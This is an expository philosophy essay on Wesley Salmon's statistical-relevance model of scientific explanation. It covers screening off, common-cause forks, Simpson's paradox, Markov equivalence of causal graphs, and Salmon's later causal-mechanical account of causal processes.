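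Salmon described a series of increasingly good explanations of a storm. A drop in pressure inside the house is a better factor than the barometer reading, because the barometer may be faulty. A widespread drop is better still, because a tightly sealed house or a prank could make the indoor pressure misleading. Each better factor makes the previous one irrelevant. Salmon allowed that the barometer has some explanatory value for people who don't know that it is only a symptom. This concession fits badly with his demand that classes be homogeneous in fact, since people's ignorance of air pressure doesn't increase the barometer's influence on storms. He could have said that the barometer never explained the storm, because the classes defined by its readings were never homogeneous.

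The rule removes some real causes as well as symptoms. Salmon's other example was measles, which we might try to explain by the patient's spots, by exposure to someone with the disease or by the presence of the virus. The virus screens off the spots, as it should. But if exposure leads to measles only through the virus, the virus screens off the exposure too. A parent who says that a child caught measles from a classmate has surely explained something. Part of Meixner's objection to the model was that later causes screen off earlier ones, and Salmon accepted that they do.

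Salmon was pleased that the rule's definition uses only probabilities. He wrote that he had dealt with the barometer without having to introduce an independent concept of causation.

### Conjunctive forks

Reichenbach had used screening off to say when a correlation needs a causal explanation. His common cause principle appeared in *The Direction of Time* in 1956, three years after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, the principle applies when A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, although neither causes the other. There must then be an earlier common cause, C, that satisfies four conditions:

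> P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
> P(A and B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
> P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
> P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

Reichenbach called three events related in this way a conjunctive fork. The two equations require A and B to be independent whether C is present or absent. The two inequalities require C to make each of them more probable. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, illustrated the fork with colour blindness in two brothers. If one brother is colour-blind, the other is more likely to be, because their mother may carry the gene. But once we know that she carries it, the first brother's condition doesn't change the probability that the second is colour-blind, unless they are identical twins.

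The barometer, the storm and the pressure also form a conjunctive fork. On low-pressure days, a low reading and a storm occur together with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On other days the figure is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Overall they occur together on 37 per cent of days, whereas independent events with the same frequencies would do so on only 25 per cent. The four conditions guarantee an excess of this kind, because the two equations imply that

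P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)],

and the two inequalities make both brackets positive. Here the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is exactly the difference between 0.37 and 0.25. The difference that pressure makes to the reading and the difference it makes to storms account for the whole correlation, with nothing left over for the barometer to contribute. This is what people mean when they call a correlation spurious.

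The principle concerns kinds of events, so we can't use it to determine what happened on a particular day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two effects can occur together without their usual common cause. In the table, a low reading and a storm coincide on 370 days, and on 10 of those days the pressure was not low. To explain a particular storm, we therefore have to find out what the pressure was rather than infer it from the coincidence alone.

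Some correlations in historical records have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other. A defender of the common cause principle can reply that successive years are not independent samples, since a high sea level one year makes a high level likely the next, and so the records do not show a correlation between probabilities. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same reply might exclude many of the standard examples of the principle, since illnesses, too, often last from one day to the next.

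Not every conjunctive fork contains a common cause. In *The Causal Structure of the World*, a lecture published after his death, Salmon (2010) discussed a case by Ellis Crasnow. An executive usually takes the eight o'clock bus to work and makes her own coffee. On days when she takes the seven o'clock bus, she finds that her secretary has already made coffee and that an associate from elsewhere has come to meet her. The early bus satisfies all four conditions with respect to the coffee and the associate's visit, but it causes neither. An appointment that someone made by telephone the day before causes all three. Some common causes also fail to screen off their effects from one another, as Salmon came to accept in 1978.

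In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour (2023) judged Reichenbach's attempt to connect probability with causal order a failure, though one well ahead of its time. One difficulty is that Reichenbach used "screening off" ambiguously, sometimes seeming to require independence for every value of the screening factor and sometimes only for a particular value. Salmon's definition is the weaker kind, because it considers only cases in which D is present. The difference matters if our categories are crude. Suppose "not low" covers both moderate and high pressure. On days when the pressure is low, the barometer reading may add no information about the storm, but on other days it may still help us distinguish moderate pressure from high, and so remain relevant to storms.

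### The theatre company

Reichenbach also used conjunctive forks in his account of time. We explain coincidences by their common causes and never by their common effects, and he hoped to base the direction of time on this asymmetry. His example of a common cause, which Salmon took over, was a meal shared by a theatre company whose members sometimes all fall ill on the same day. This happens more often than it would if their illnesses were independent, because the actors eat together and occasionally share spoiled food. One actor's illness doesn't cause another's. The meal screens off one illness from the other, just as air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

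The two illnesses also have a common effect, the cancellation of the performance. Salmon wanted to show from probabilities alone that the meal explains the joint illness and the cancellation does not. He planned to prove that the meal screens off the cancellation from the joint illness but that the cancellation doesn't screen off the meal. Under the screening-off rule, we would then keep the meal and drop the cancellation.

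Suppose that spoiled food makes both actors ill with probability 0.6. The company always cancels when both are ill, and it cancels 5 per cent of its other performances for unrelated reasons. On 100 days with a spoiled meal, both actors will be ill on about 60, and the company will cancel every time. It will also cancel on 2 of the other 40 days. Both actors are therefore ill on 60 of the 62 days with a cancellation and on none of the 38 days when the play goes ahead:

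> P(both ill | spoiled meal) = 0.6
> P(both ill | spoiled meal and cancellation) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97
> P(both ill | spoiled meal and performance) = 0

If the meal screened off the cancellation, these three probabilities would be equal. A barometer reading is evidence about the storm only through the pressure, so we no longer need it once we know the pressure. But the cancellation is an effect of the actors' illness, so the illness and the cancellation remain relevant to each other even when we know about the meal.

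So the model does not exclude the cancellation. Suppose that without spoiled food both actors fall ill on one day in a thousand. If the company cancels after a wholesome meal, the probability that both are ill is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 0.02. If it cancels after a spoiled meal, the probability is 0.97. The meal and the cancellation each change the probability of illness even when we know about the other, so neither screens off the other and a homogeneous partition has to use both.

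The result is worse if the company cancels only when both actors are ill. A cancellation then makes it certain that both are ill, with or without the spoiled meal. The cancellation therefore screens off the meal, and under the rule we must explain the illness by the cancellation and leave out the meal.

Salmon did notice that the cancellation is further evidence of illness. He admitted that the meal does not screen it off "without further qualification", and then wrote, "At this point experiment must be admitted." The company could hire substitutes who never eat with the regular cast, so that the play goes on even if both stars are ill, or it could cancel when everyone is well. If the company decides whether to perform without regard to the actors' health, the probability of joint illness after a spoiled meal is the same whether or not there is a performance. This gave Salmon the equation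 he needed, with both probabilities equal to 0.6 in our example.

Salmon described a similar experiment for the meal, in which the company could make sure that the two actors never ate food from the same source and record how often both were ill when it cancelled. He compared this with how often both were ill when it cancelled after they had shared a spoiled meal under the usual conditions. The two frequencies differ, so the cancellation does not screen off the meal. Salmon concluded from the two experiments that tampering with the frequency of spoiled meals affects the frequency of joint illness, while tampering with the frequency of cancellations does not.

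That is a good reason for saying that the food explains the illness, but it is different from the one Salmon set out to give. His equation holds on days when an experimenter decides whether to cancel, but not on ordinary days, when the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.6. The same confusion occurs earlier in his paper, where he argued that without a common cause, a cancellation makes the joint illness no more probable than chance would. On ordinary days without spoiled food, a cancellation raises the probability of joint illness from 0.001 to about 0.02.

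Reichenbach had faced a similar problem. According to Glymour, he recognised that two independent causes can become dependent once we condition on their common effect, but he wrongly thought this unusual. To rule out common effects as explanations of coincidences, he relied on what Glymour calls a "No Fatalism" principle, which forbids explaining earlier associations by later events. He did not derive this principle from the frequencies.

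Salmon could have adopted a similar prohibition and allowed only factors that occur before the event. Patrick Suppes required causes to precede their effects in his theory of probabilistic causation, and Salmon himself later defined homogeneity using only earlier events. This restriction removes the cancellation. But in 1971 Salmon counted his model's ability to account for the asymmetry in time as a virtue, which he could not have done if he had assumed the asymmetry. He would also still have needed screening off, because the barometer falls before the storm and a rule about time would not exclude it.

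### The flagpole and its shadow

Salmon treated an example by Sylvain Bromberger in the same way. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun determine the length of the pole's shadow. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can also calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. This is a difficulty for the view that explanations are arguments, because both calculations are valid.

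Salmon first answered with physics. The pole absorbs some of the light before the light beside it reaches the ground, so the pole's part in the process comes before the shadow's. This is convincing, but it requires knowing which physical processes are at work, and a table of frequencies does not contain that information.

He then tried to give a statistical answer by treating the flagpole as a coincidence. He imagined it as two parts, a top and a bottom, which are in their proper places together far more often than they would be by chance, because flagpole makers put them there. The makers' work corresponds to the spoiled meal, the standing pole to the joint illness, and the shadow to the cancelled play. Salmon claimed that the makers' work screens off the shadow from the standing pole.

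On ordinary sunny days, Salmon's equation holds only if the makers never fail. Suppose that they leave one job in ten unfinished and that nothing else casts such a shadow. If we know that they have been at work, the probability that the pole is standing is 0.9, and seeing its full shadow raises this to 1. Salmon obtained his equation by imagining that other lights illuminate the ground, that mirrors deflect the sun's rays, or that someone produces the shadow by other means. He conceded that the analysis might need "the same sort of appeal to experiment" as the theatre company example.

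Salmon's version also changes Bromberger's question from why the pole has a certain height to why there is a pole at all. One could extend his answer to include the height the makers intended, but the shadow would still be evidence of whether they achieved it.

### Observed and experimental frequencies

Both examples depend on a distinction that Salmon's notation cannot express. He wrote P(both ill | spoiled meal and cancellation) for the frequency we observe when the company cancels for its usual reasons, and he wrote the same thing for the frequency when an experimenter decides. With the notation for interventions, we can write the experimental result as

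P(both ill | spoiled meal, do(cancel)) = P(both ill | spoiled meal, do(perform)) = 0.6.

This is compatible with the observed probabilities of 0.97 and 0. The distinction also applies to the barometer. The probability of a storm is 0.74 on days when we observe a low reading. If we push the needle down by hand every day, storms still occur on half of all days, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.50.

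Shalizi makes this criticism in his review of the 1971 book. He writes that Salmon knew the difference between observing and intervening, and appealed to possible experiments to get screening off, but that his formalism had no place for them. Shalizi adds that the 1984 book has the same gap. The natural remedy would be to put two cases in the same cell when setting the factors to either case's values would give the outcome the same probability. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt later worked out partitions of this kind.

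A defender of the original model might reply that experiments yield frequencies too. If the reference class includes only days on which a coin toss decides whether the play goes ahead, the meal does screen off the cancellation, and ordinary conditional probabilities can express this. This is correct, but the illness we wanted to explain happened on an ordinary day, and among ordinary days the meal does not screen it off. We therefore need a reason to consult the experimental class. The obvious one is that the coin toss replaces the usual causes of a cancellation and has no other influence on the actors' health. This reason is causal, and the definition of homogeneity does not supply it.

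The appeal to experiment is a serious problem for Salmon's claim that he could manage without an independent concept of causation, though not for a scientist who only wants to know whether the food was responsible. If we have measured the pressure, screening off in observed frequencies is enough to rule out the barometer. To rule out the cancelled play and the shadow, Salmon had to ask what would happen if someone interfered, and he was not confident that he had succeeded. He admitted that the effects of an event are "not statistically irrelevant" to it, which made it hard to say exactly what asymmetry he was trying to capture. At the end of the paper he wrote that he would have "serious misgivings" about his theory of explanation if nobody could carry through a statistical analysis of causation.

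## What statistical relevance cannot settle about causes

After stating the SR model in 1971, Salmon wrote, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" In a 1978 footnote, he repeated the question and said he now had at least part of the answer, which was that one could ask for the causes.

### Salmon's change of mind

The "serious misgivings" that Salmon had foreseen developed gradually. He recalled in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that he knew by about 1970 that the model might not cover explanations that use scientific theories, such as the explanation of the gas laws by the motion of molecules. He proposed the title "Theoretical Explanation" for a 1973 conference in Bristol, but the paper he then wrote was about causal explanation. In 1977 he published one paper against the idea that explanations are arguments and another on how causal influence travels from place to place, and he continued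 this work in a 1980 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he was convinced that an account based on physical processes could handle cases that troubled other probabilistic theories of causation, including Reichenbach's and Suppes's.

In his March 1978 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, published as *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon said he no longer believed that a collection of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". He still required the factors and their probabilities, but he now also required a causal explanation of why the factors were relevant.

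Salmon's example was a group of 2,235 soldiers who had watched an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. Eight of them developed leukaemia, more than normal. Studies of survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found that the probability of leukaemia depends on distance from the explosion. In 1971 Salmon would have explained a soldier's illness by citing that distance and other relevant factors. In 1978 he thought that the relevance of the distance also had to be explained, by the radiation that reached the soldier and damaged his cells. Hempel had withdrawn his high-probability requirement, one of the main points on which they disagreed, shortly before Salmon gave up his own model.

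We can set out the argument against the SR model like this:

Explaining an event requires identifying its causes. Salmon's statistical-relevance (SR) model supplies only probabilities, which do not determine causes. An account of an event can therefore satisfy the SR model and still not explain the event.

### Whether explanation needs causes

Salmon used the example of the tides to argue that explanations need causes. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they rightly believed that they did not understand the tides. Salmon said that non-causal regularities "cry out to be explained". They can also lead us to explain a cause by its effect. If someone inflates an air mattress to a known pressure, and we know its volume and temperature, we can use the ideal gas law to calculate how much air went in. But the resulting pressure doesn't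 explain why the person put in that amount.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), argued that we also need to know about causes to decide what to do. TIAA, a company that insures college teachers, had written to her that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by ordinary commercial companies, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Both statements can be true. Cartwright called the first a law of association and the second a causal law, and she argued that nothing weaker than causal laws could separate effective strategies from ineffective ones.

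Some philosophers deny that explanation always requires causes. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, held that people explain something by answering a question that begins with "why", so philosophers who want to understand explanation have to study these questions and the contexts in which people ask them. On this view, we might cite causes only when the person asking wants to know about them. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, replied that attending to context does not remove the old problems. They argued that unless van Fraassen further limited what counts as an answer, his theory would let anything explain anything.

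Physics provides a better objection. As Woodward pointed out in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, special relativity explains why a moving clock runs slow by the geometry of space and time. Lorentz's earlier theory had explained such effects causally, by electromagnetic forces, but physicists do not regard the modern explanation as defective for not citing a cause. It would therefore be too strong to claim that every explanation cites causes. But the argument against the SR model needs only the claim that we must cite causes to explain the events Salmon hoped to explain, such as storms, infections and cases of food poisoning.

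The main dispute is about whether probabilities determine causes, because it is harder to deny that the SR model supplies only probabilities. Salmon appealed to experiments, but they were never part of the model's definition. If we revised the definition to include the results of interventions, the model would supply causal information, but it would no longer rely on statistical relevance alone.

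### Three causal structures with the same probabilities

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this section's graphs, no variable can cause itself through other variables. The barometer example is a fork, because pressure affects both the reading and the storm. The arrows would run differently in two hypothetical worlds, one where barometers control the air pressure and another where storms lower the pressure, which then moves the needle.

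> Fork: reading ← pressure → storm
> Chain: reading → pressure → storm
> Reversed chain: storm → pressure → reading

To connect graphs with probabilities, we need an assumption called the causal Markov condition. It states that once we know a variable's direct causes, no other variables except its own effects give us more information about it. All three graphs then imply that the reading and the storm are independent given the pressure, and none implies any other independence.

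The three worlds can also have exactly the same frequencies. For example, days with low pressure, a low reading and a storm can make up 36 per cent of all days in each world. In the fork, the pressure is low on half of all days, and on those days the reading is low 90 per cent of the time and storms occur 80 per cent of the time. In the chain, half of all days have a low reading, the pressure is low on 90 per cent of them, and storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days. In the reversed chain, storms occur on half of all days, the pressure is low on 80 per cent of those days, and the reading is low on 90 per cent of low-pressure days. In each case, the frequency is the product of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.36. The other seven combinations of pressure, reading and storm also have the same frequencies in all three worlds.

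An experimenter could still distinguish the three worlds:

| Causal structure | Frequency of storms when we observe a low reading | When we set the reading to low | When we set the pressure to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chain | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Reversed chain | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The SR model divides days by pressure in all three worlds, so it gives the same explanation of a storm in each. In the reversed chain, the model therefore explains the storm by the storm's own effect.

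Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent. In *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), Verma and Pearl show that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. The fork and both chains are therefore equivalent to one another. A graph in which the reading and the storm both affect the pressure is not equivalent to them, because it makes the reading and the storm independent until we learn the pressure. Similarly, two unrelated reasons for cancelling a play become relevant to each other once we know it was cancelled.

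Three variables allow 25 possible graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. Only four graphs are alone in their class: the graph with no arrows and the three in which two unlinked variables both affect the third. In *Statistical Indistinguishability*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) concluded that without experiments, this kind of equivalence limits every possible method of inferring causes from statistics.

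We know from physics and from experience with barometers that they don't control the weather. Time order is more useful to someone who wants to avoid causal assumptions. If the pressure falls first, the needle moves next and the storm comes last, only the fork fits. But in 1971 Salmon hoped to derive the direction of explanation from the statistics, not to assume it. Time order also doesn't help when the records do not show which event came first, or when they leave out a common cause.

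### Compton scattering and van Fraassen's criticism

Salmon had relied on common causes to screen off their effects from one another. Van Fraassen convinced him in 1977 that they do not always do so, though the two disagreed about what was wrong with Reichenbach's account. Salmon's example was Compton scattering, in which a high-energy photon strikes an electron, and the electron flies off with the energy that the photon loses.

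Let C be the collision, A the result that the photon emerges with a particular lower energy, and B the result that the electron leaves with the remaining energy. Salmon supposed that A and B each have a probability of 0.1 given C. If the collision screened off A from B, they would occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But because energy is conserved, each occurs only if the other does, so the true figure is 0.1. Salmon called this an interactive fork, and defined it by the inequality

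P(A and B | C) > P(A | C) × P(B | C).

In Reichenbach's conjunctive forks, the two sides are equal. The soldiers' leukaemia cases form such a fork, because the radiation that reaches one man travels independently of the radiation that reaches another.

A fuller description of the collision would restore the equality only if it made the result either certain or impossible. Let D be the fuller description and p the probability of A given D. Because A and B always occur together, p is also the probability given D of B, and of both together. Screening off then requires p = p², so p must be 0 or 1. For colliding billiard balls we can probably find such a description, but Salmon chose Compton scattering because there is good reason to think that nobody could predict its result with certainty, even in principle. He suggested that Reichenbach had overlooked interactive forks because in many of Reichenbach's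 examples the cause makes both effects certain. In those cases p is 1, and the equality holds.

Interactive forks weaken the inference from probabilities to causes. In Compton scattering, for example, the energies of the photon and the electron remain correlated after we take account of everything that happened beforehand, although neither influences the other. Salmon's later rule that only earlier events may divide a class doesn't always solve the problem. If one detector records the photon before another records the electron, the earlier record raises the probability of the later one from 0.1 to 1. On the SR model, the photon's energy would then help explain the electron's.

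Salmon responded by widening the principle of the common cause to cover both kinds of fork. Van Fraassen went further and denied that we must always look for a common cause, and Forster sided with him in *Unification and Scientific Realism Revisited*. Quantum mechanics supports them because, as Woodward noted, well-known theorems seem to rule out any common-cause mechanism for certain correlations between separated particles. This casts doubt on both Salmon's old theory of explanation and his new one, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer causes from probabilities.

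### Smoking, exercise and Simpson's paradox

Cartwright's main argument concerned associations that reverse when we divide a population. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease and exercise prevents it, and that, for some reason, most smokers exercise and most non-smokers do not. With invented figures for 2,000 people, the result might look like this:

| Group | Smokers | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with heart disease |
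|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| People who do not | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) |

Smokers have more heart disease than non-smokers both among people who exercise and among people who do not, yet they have much less in the population as a whole. This is Simpson's paradox. The smokers' overall rate is low because nine in ten of them exercise.

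To find out whether smoking is harmful, we should compare people who are alike in exercise. Cartwright generalized this into the rule that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every group of cases that are alike in all the other causes of E. To measure how well a strategy works, she averaged the probability of E over these groups, weighting each by its share of the whole population. Here half the people exercise, so the rate of heart disease would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30 if everybody smoked and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225 if nobody did.

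The calculation assumes that smoking doesn't affect whether people exercise. If people instead took up exercise because they smoke and worry about their health, the table would stay the same, but exercise would be one of the ways in which smoking affects the heart. The rate of heart disease would be 14 per cent if everybody smoked, with nine in ten exercising, and 36.5 per cent if nobody smoked. Smoking would reduce heart disease overall, and dividing people by whether they exercise would hide this. Cartwright's rule therefore forbids us to hold fixed any factor that C itself causes, which means we have to know some causes already to apply it. She accepted this and said that the rule was not an analysis of causation.

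The SR model requires a homogeneous partition, so it compares four cells here, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, rather than smokers with non-smokers as a whole. A defender of Salmon can therefore fairly reject the charge that Simpson's paradox makes the model choose the wrong cells. But the four cells are the same in both stories, although smoking protects people in one and harms them in the other. We can use the partition to predict what will happen to a person whose habits we know, but not what would happen if those habits changed.

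Cartwright also thought that a partition could be too fine. Her real-world example was graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university rejected a larger share of women than of men (a slip in Cartwright's paper reverses the two) and was accused of discrimination. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell then compared men and women within each of 85 departments. In most departments, women got in about as often as men, and in some more often. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

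This seems to clear the university. But suppose the difference had disappeared when someone divided the applicants by roller-skating skill. Nobody would accept that as a defence, even if the arithmetic were identical. Cartwright's explanation was that applying to a popular department is the kind of thing that causes rejection, and being a good skater is not. So we use what we already believe about causes to decide which partition to trust.

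Cartwright argued that correlations like the one with skating ability can persist over time and across random samples, and can pass any statistical test we would be willing to require in general. Anyone who dismisses them as chance patterns in a limited sample, which would drop out if we knew the true probabilities, needs a reason that doesn't already rely on causal knowledge. I find this less convincing than the smoking example, which doesn't depend on sample size, because Salmon defined probabilities as limits in an endless series, and a stable correlation with skating would itself suggest some causal connection we had missed. Otte later argued that Simpson's paradox can arise in a way Cartwright's theory cannot handle, and Eells defended her solution in *Cartwright and Otte on Simpson's Paradox*.

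Cartwright used another pair of cases against Salmon's claim that an explanation may lower an event's probability. We pick a piece of polonium or a piece of uranium at random and put it in front of a Geiger counter. The probability of many clicks is 0.9 with the polonium, 0.1 with the uranium and 0.5 overall. If we pick the uranium and hear many clicks, the uranium explains them, even though it made them less likely. Suppose instead we spray poison oak with one of two weedkillers, also picked at random. One kills 90 per cent of plants and the other 10 per cent, so the stronger one lowers a plant's probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.1. If a plant sprayed with the stronger one survives, the weedkiller doesn't explain its survival.

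The probabilities are the same in the uranium and weedkiller cases, so the SR model has to treat them alike. Cartwright distinguished them by holding other causes fixed. Adding uranium makes clicks more probable whether or not polonium is present, while adding weedkiller makes survival less probable. Salmon could have insisted that the weedkiller belongs in a full account of the plant's survival, since it shows how lucky the plant was. But he would then have had to admit that a factor can belong in the account without helping to bring about the event.

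### Unmeasured common causes

The barometer was no problem for the SR model when we had measured the pressure. If nobody has measured it, nothing in the data screens off the reading. Storms occur on 74 per cent of days with a low reading and 26 per cent of the others, and we have no way to divide either group further, so the reading looks just like a cause.

More data of the same kind make the problem worse. Suppose we add a second barometer that is also right on 90 per cent of days, and whose errors are independent of the first's. Storms follow on about 79 per cent of days when both read low, 50 per cent when they disagree, and 21 per cent when neither reads low. Each barometer remains relevant when we know the other's reading. On Salmon's measure, one barometer removes 0.23 of the inhomogeneity and two remove 0.28, so the explanation appears to improve. Every further barometer of this kind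 would count as another relevant factor, even though none of them affects the weather.

Salmon's demand for classes that are homogeneous in fact excludes these explanations, since the pressure divides the days whether or not anyone has measured it. But this defence is of little use with real data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, it is unlikely that any of the medical and social examples in the debate meet the strict standard. In practice people must settle for epistemic homogeneity, and a partition can meet that standard even when an unmeasured common cause has made a symptom look relevant.

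### How much statistics can recover

We can still learn a good deal about causes from statistics if we make some general assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition. Another is faithfulness, the assumption that the only independencies in the data are those that the causal graph implies. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation. In Cartwright's example, the harm from smoking and the benefit from exercise could balance so precisely that smoking and heart disease were independent in the whole population. Someone who assumed faithfulness in that case would wrongly conclude that smoking had no effect. Such a precise balance would usually be a remarkable coincidence, so the assumption is often reasonable. Zhang and Spirtes (2016) note in *The three faces of faithfulness* that it also lets algorithms for finding causes run faster and reach reliable answers from smaller samples.

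If we also assume that there are no unmeasured common causes and no causal loops, then with enough data we can find all the links between the variables and the direction of some of them. In the barometer example, we can learn that the reading and the storm have no direct link, but not whether the reading affects the storm through the pressure.

On average, few graphs remain. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports counts for up to ten variables, and with ten, the average equivalence class contains about 3.7 graphs. Around 7 per cent of graphs seem to be alone in their class, so for these the assumptions and the statistics fix every arrow. Cartwright allowed for such cases when she wrote that some probabilities fit only one set of causal laws. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the expected size of a randomly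 picked graph's class stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are.

These averages give every graph equal weight, and most graphs have many arrows. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, studied graphs with few arrows, which they thought more realistic. They proved that if each variable has only a few links, the number of equivalent graphs typically grows almost exponentially with the number of variables, because such graphs contain many separate arrows that we can reverse without changing the independencies. Each of these arrows doubles the number of equivalent graphs, so twenty of them give more than a million.

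Jahn and colleagues also considered graphs with unmeasured common causes. For n variables, the expected number of equivalent graphs is at least exponential in n². These graphs can differ even in which variables have a direct causal link, whereas we could discover those links if every common cause were in the data. The two barometers are a small example of this difficulty.

So the reply shows that probabilities are good evidence about causes, and sometimes conclusive given the right assumptions. It doesn't rescue the SR model, because those assumptions are about how causes produce probabilities, and Salmon had hoped to do without an independent concept of causation. Woodward similarly described Salmon's theory by 1984 as one in which statistical relations provide evidence for causal claims, and only the causal claims explain. Salmon had already disagreed with Reichenbach about this in 1978.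 Reichenbach believed that one could define conjunctive forks and other causal relations entirely by statistics, but Salmon now thought that one also had to find the physical processes that connect a cause to its effects.

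## Salmon's causal-mechanical account and the relevance problem it met

On Salmon's causal-mechanical account, we explain an event by describing the causal processes and interactions that led up to it. Many things that move continuously through space carry no influence from one place to another, so in his 1984 book Salmon proposed a way to identify the processes that do.

### The rotating spotlight

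Salmon's favourite illustration was a spotlight rotating at the centre of a circular room. A beam of light travels from the lamp to the wall, and a spot of light travels around the wall. Both follow continuous paths and look much the same from one moment to the next. If someone puts a red filter in front of the lamp, the beam is red from the filter all the way to the wall. If someone sticks a piece of red cellophane on the wall, the spot turns red as it crosses the cellophane and then white again.

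The filter marks the beam, meaning it makes a lasting change to one of the beam's features. The spot can't carry a mark from one part of the wall to the next. Salmon, who took the idea of marking from Reichenbach, called the beam a causal process and the moving spot a pseudo-process. Shadows are pseudo-processes too. A baseball is a causal process because if a pitcher scuffs it with sandpaper, the scuff stays.

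The distinction also matters in physics, as Hitchcock (1995) explained in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*. Special relativity's speed limit applies only to causal processes, although people often summarise the theory by saying that nothing can travel faster than light. If we rotate a laser quickly enough, the spot it casts on a very distant wall will move faster than light. This breaks no law of physics, because nobody could use the spot to send a message from one part of the wall to another.

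A process can be causal without carrying a mark. The beam was a causal process before anyone added the filter, and Salmon regarded its ability to carry a mark as a sign that it was already transmitting something else, such as structure or influence.

David Hume had looked for a connection between causes and their effects and found none, so Salmon wanted to explain transmission without appealing to a hidden power. He borrowed a solution from Bertrand Russell's treatment of Zeno's arrow, the puzzle of how an arrow can move if it occupies a single place at every instant. Russell held that moving from A to B is just being at each point in between at the corresponding time. On Salmon's "at-at" theory, the beam transmits its redness from the filter to the wall simply by being red at every point in between, without any further intervention.

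The changes that processes carry begin in causal interactions, which Salmon defined as intersections of two processes that leave a lasting change in both, where neither change would have happened without the intersection. A collision that bends the fenders of two cars is an interaction, and so is Compton scattering. Two crossing light beams do not interact in this sense, because each distorts the other only at the crossing point and then continues as if they had never met. Salmon thought it plausible that all fundamental physical interactions have the same form as Compton scattering, the interactive fork.

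Salmon could now explain a soldier's leukaemia after the atomic bomb test by a causal process (the radiation) and the interaction in which it damaged his cells. He also recognised a second kind of causal explanation, which explains a thing's character by describing the mechanisms inside it.

### From marks to conserved quantities

Nancy Cartwright found a problem with the at-at theory of marks. Suppose someone puts a red lens on the lamp a few nanoseconds before someone else puts red cellophane on the wall. The spot turns red at the cellophane and then stays red, because by then the light arriving from the lamp is red. By the at-at theory alone, the spot has transmitted a mark, since it changed at one place on the wall and kept the change without further intervention at the wall.

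Salmon therefore added a condition about what would have happened otherwise. In the 1984 version, a process transmits a mark from A to B if:

In Salmon's account, a process transmits a mark from point A to point B if three conditions hold. Without interactions, the process would have kept some feature Q throughout an interval that includes A and B. A single interaction at A changes Q into Q′. The process then has Q′ at B and at every stage between A and B, without further interventions.

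This excludes Cartwright's spot, which would have turned red even without the cellophane. But Salmon wanted causation to be objective and physical, and claims about what would have happened are hard to check. He replied that controlled experiments can test them.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher was not satisfied with this reply and described a shadow that meets the new condition. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink. Someone throws an object that lands on the edge of the vehicle's shadow and slides along with it at the same speed. The shadow changes shape at one place, keeps its new shape, and would not have changed if nobody had thrown the object. Salmon (1997) added his own example in *Causality and Explanation*, in which a branch dents the roof of a passing truck and the truck's shadow has a dent from then on.

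By then Salmon had given up defining causal processes by marks. He adopted a proposal by Phil Dowe, who used conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay the same in a closed system. On Dowe's theory, an interaction occurs where two objects' paths through space and time intersect and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. A causal process is the path of an object that has a conserved quantity. A shadow's path is not a causal process, because a shadow has a shape, a size and a speed, but none of these is conserved. The theory depends on what a process has, so it doesn't need claims about what the process would otherwise have done.

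Salmon thought Dowe's theory should also require a causal process to transmit a conserved quantity, by keeping a fixed amount of it at every stage without any interaction that exchanges it. Without this condition, the series of wall patches lit by the spotlight might count as a causal process, because each patch contains energy while it is lit. The series fails the condition because the lamp supplies each patch with new energy. Dowe instead excluded the series on the ground that it isn't an object. Salmon objected that Dowe had not explained what makes something the same object from one moment to the next.

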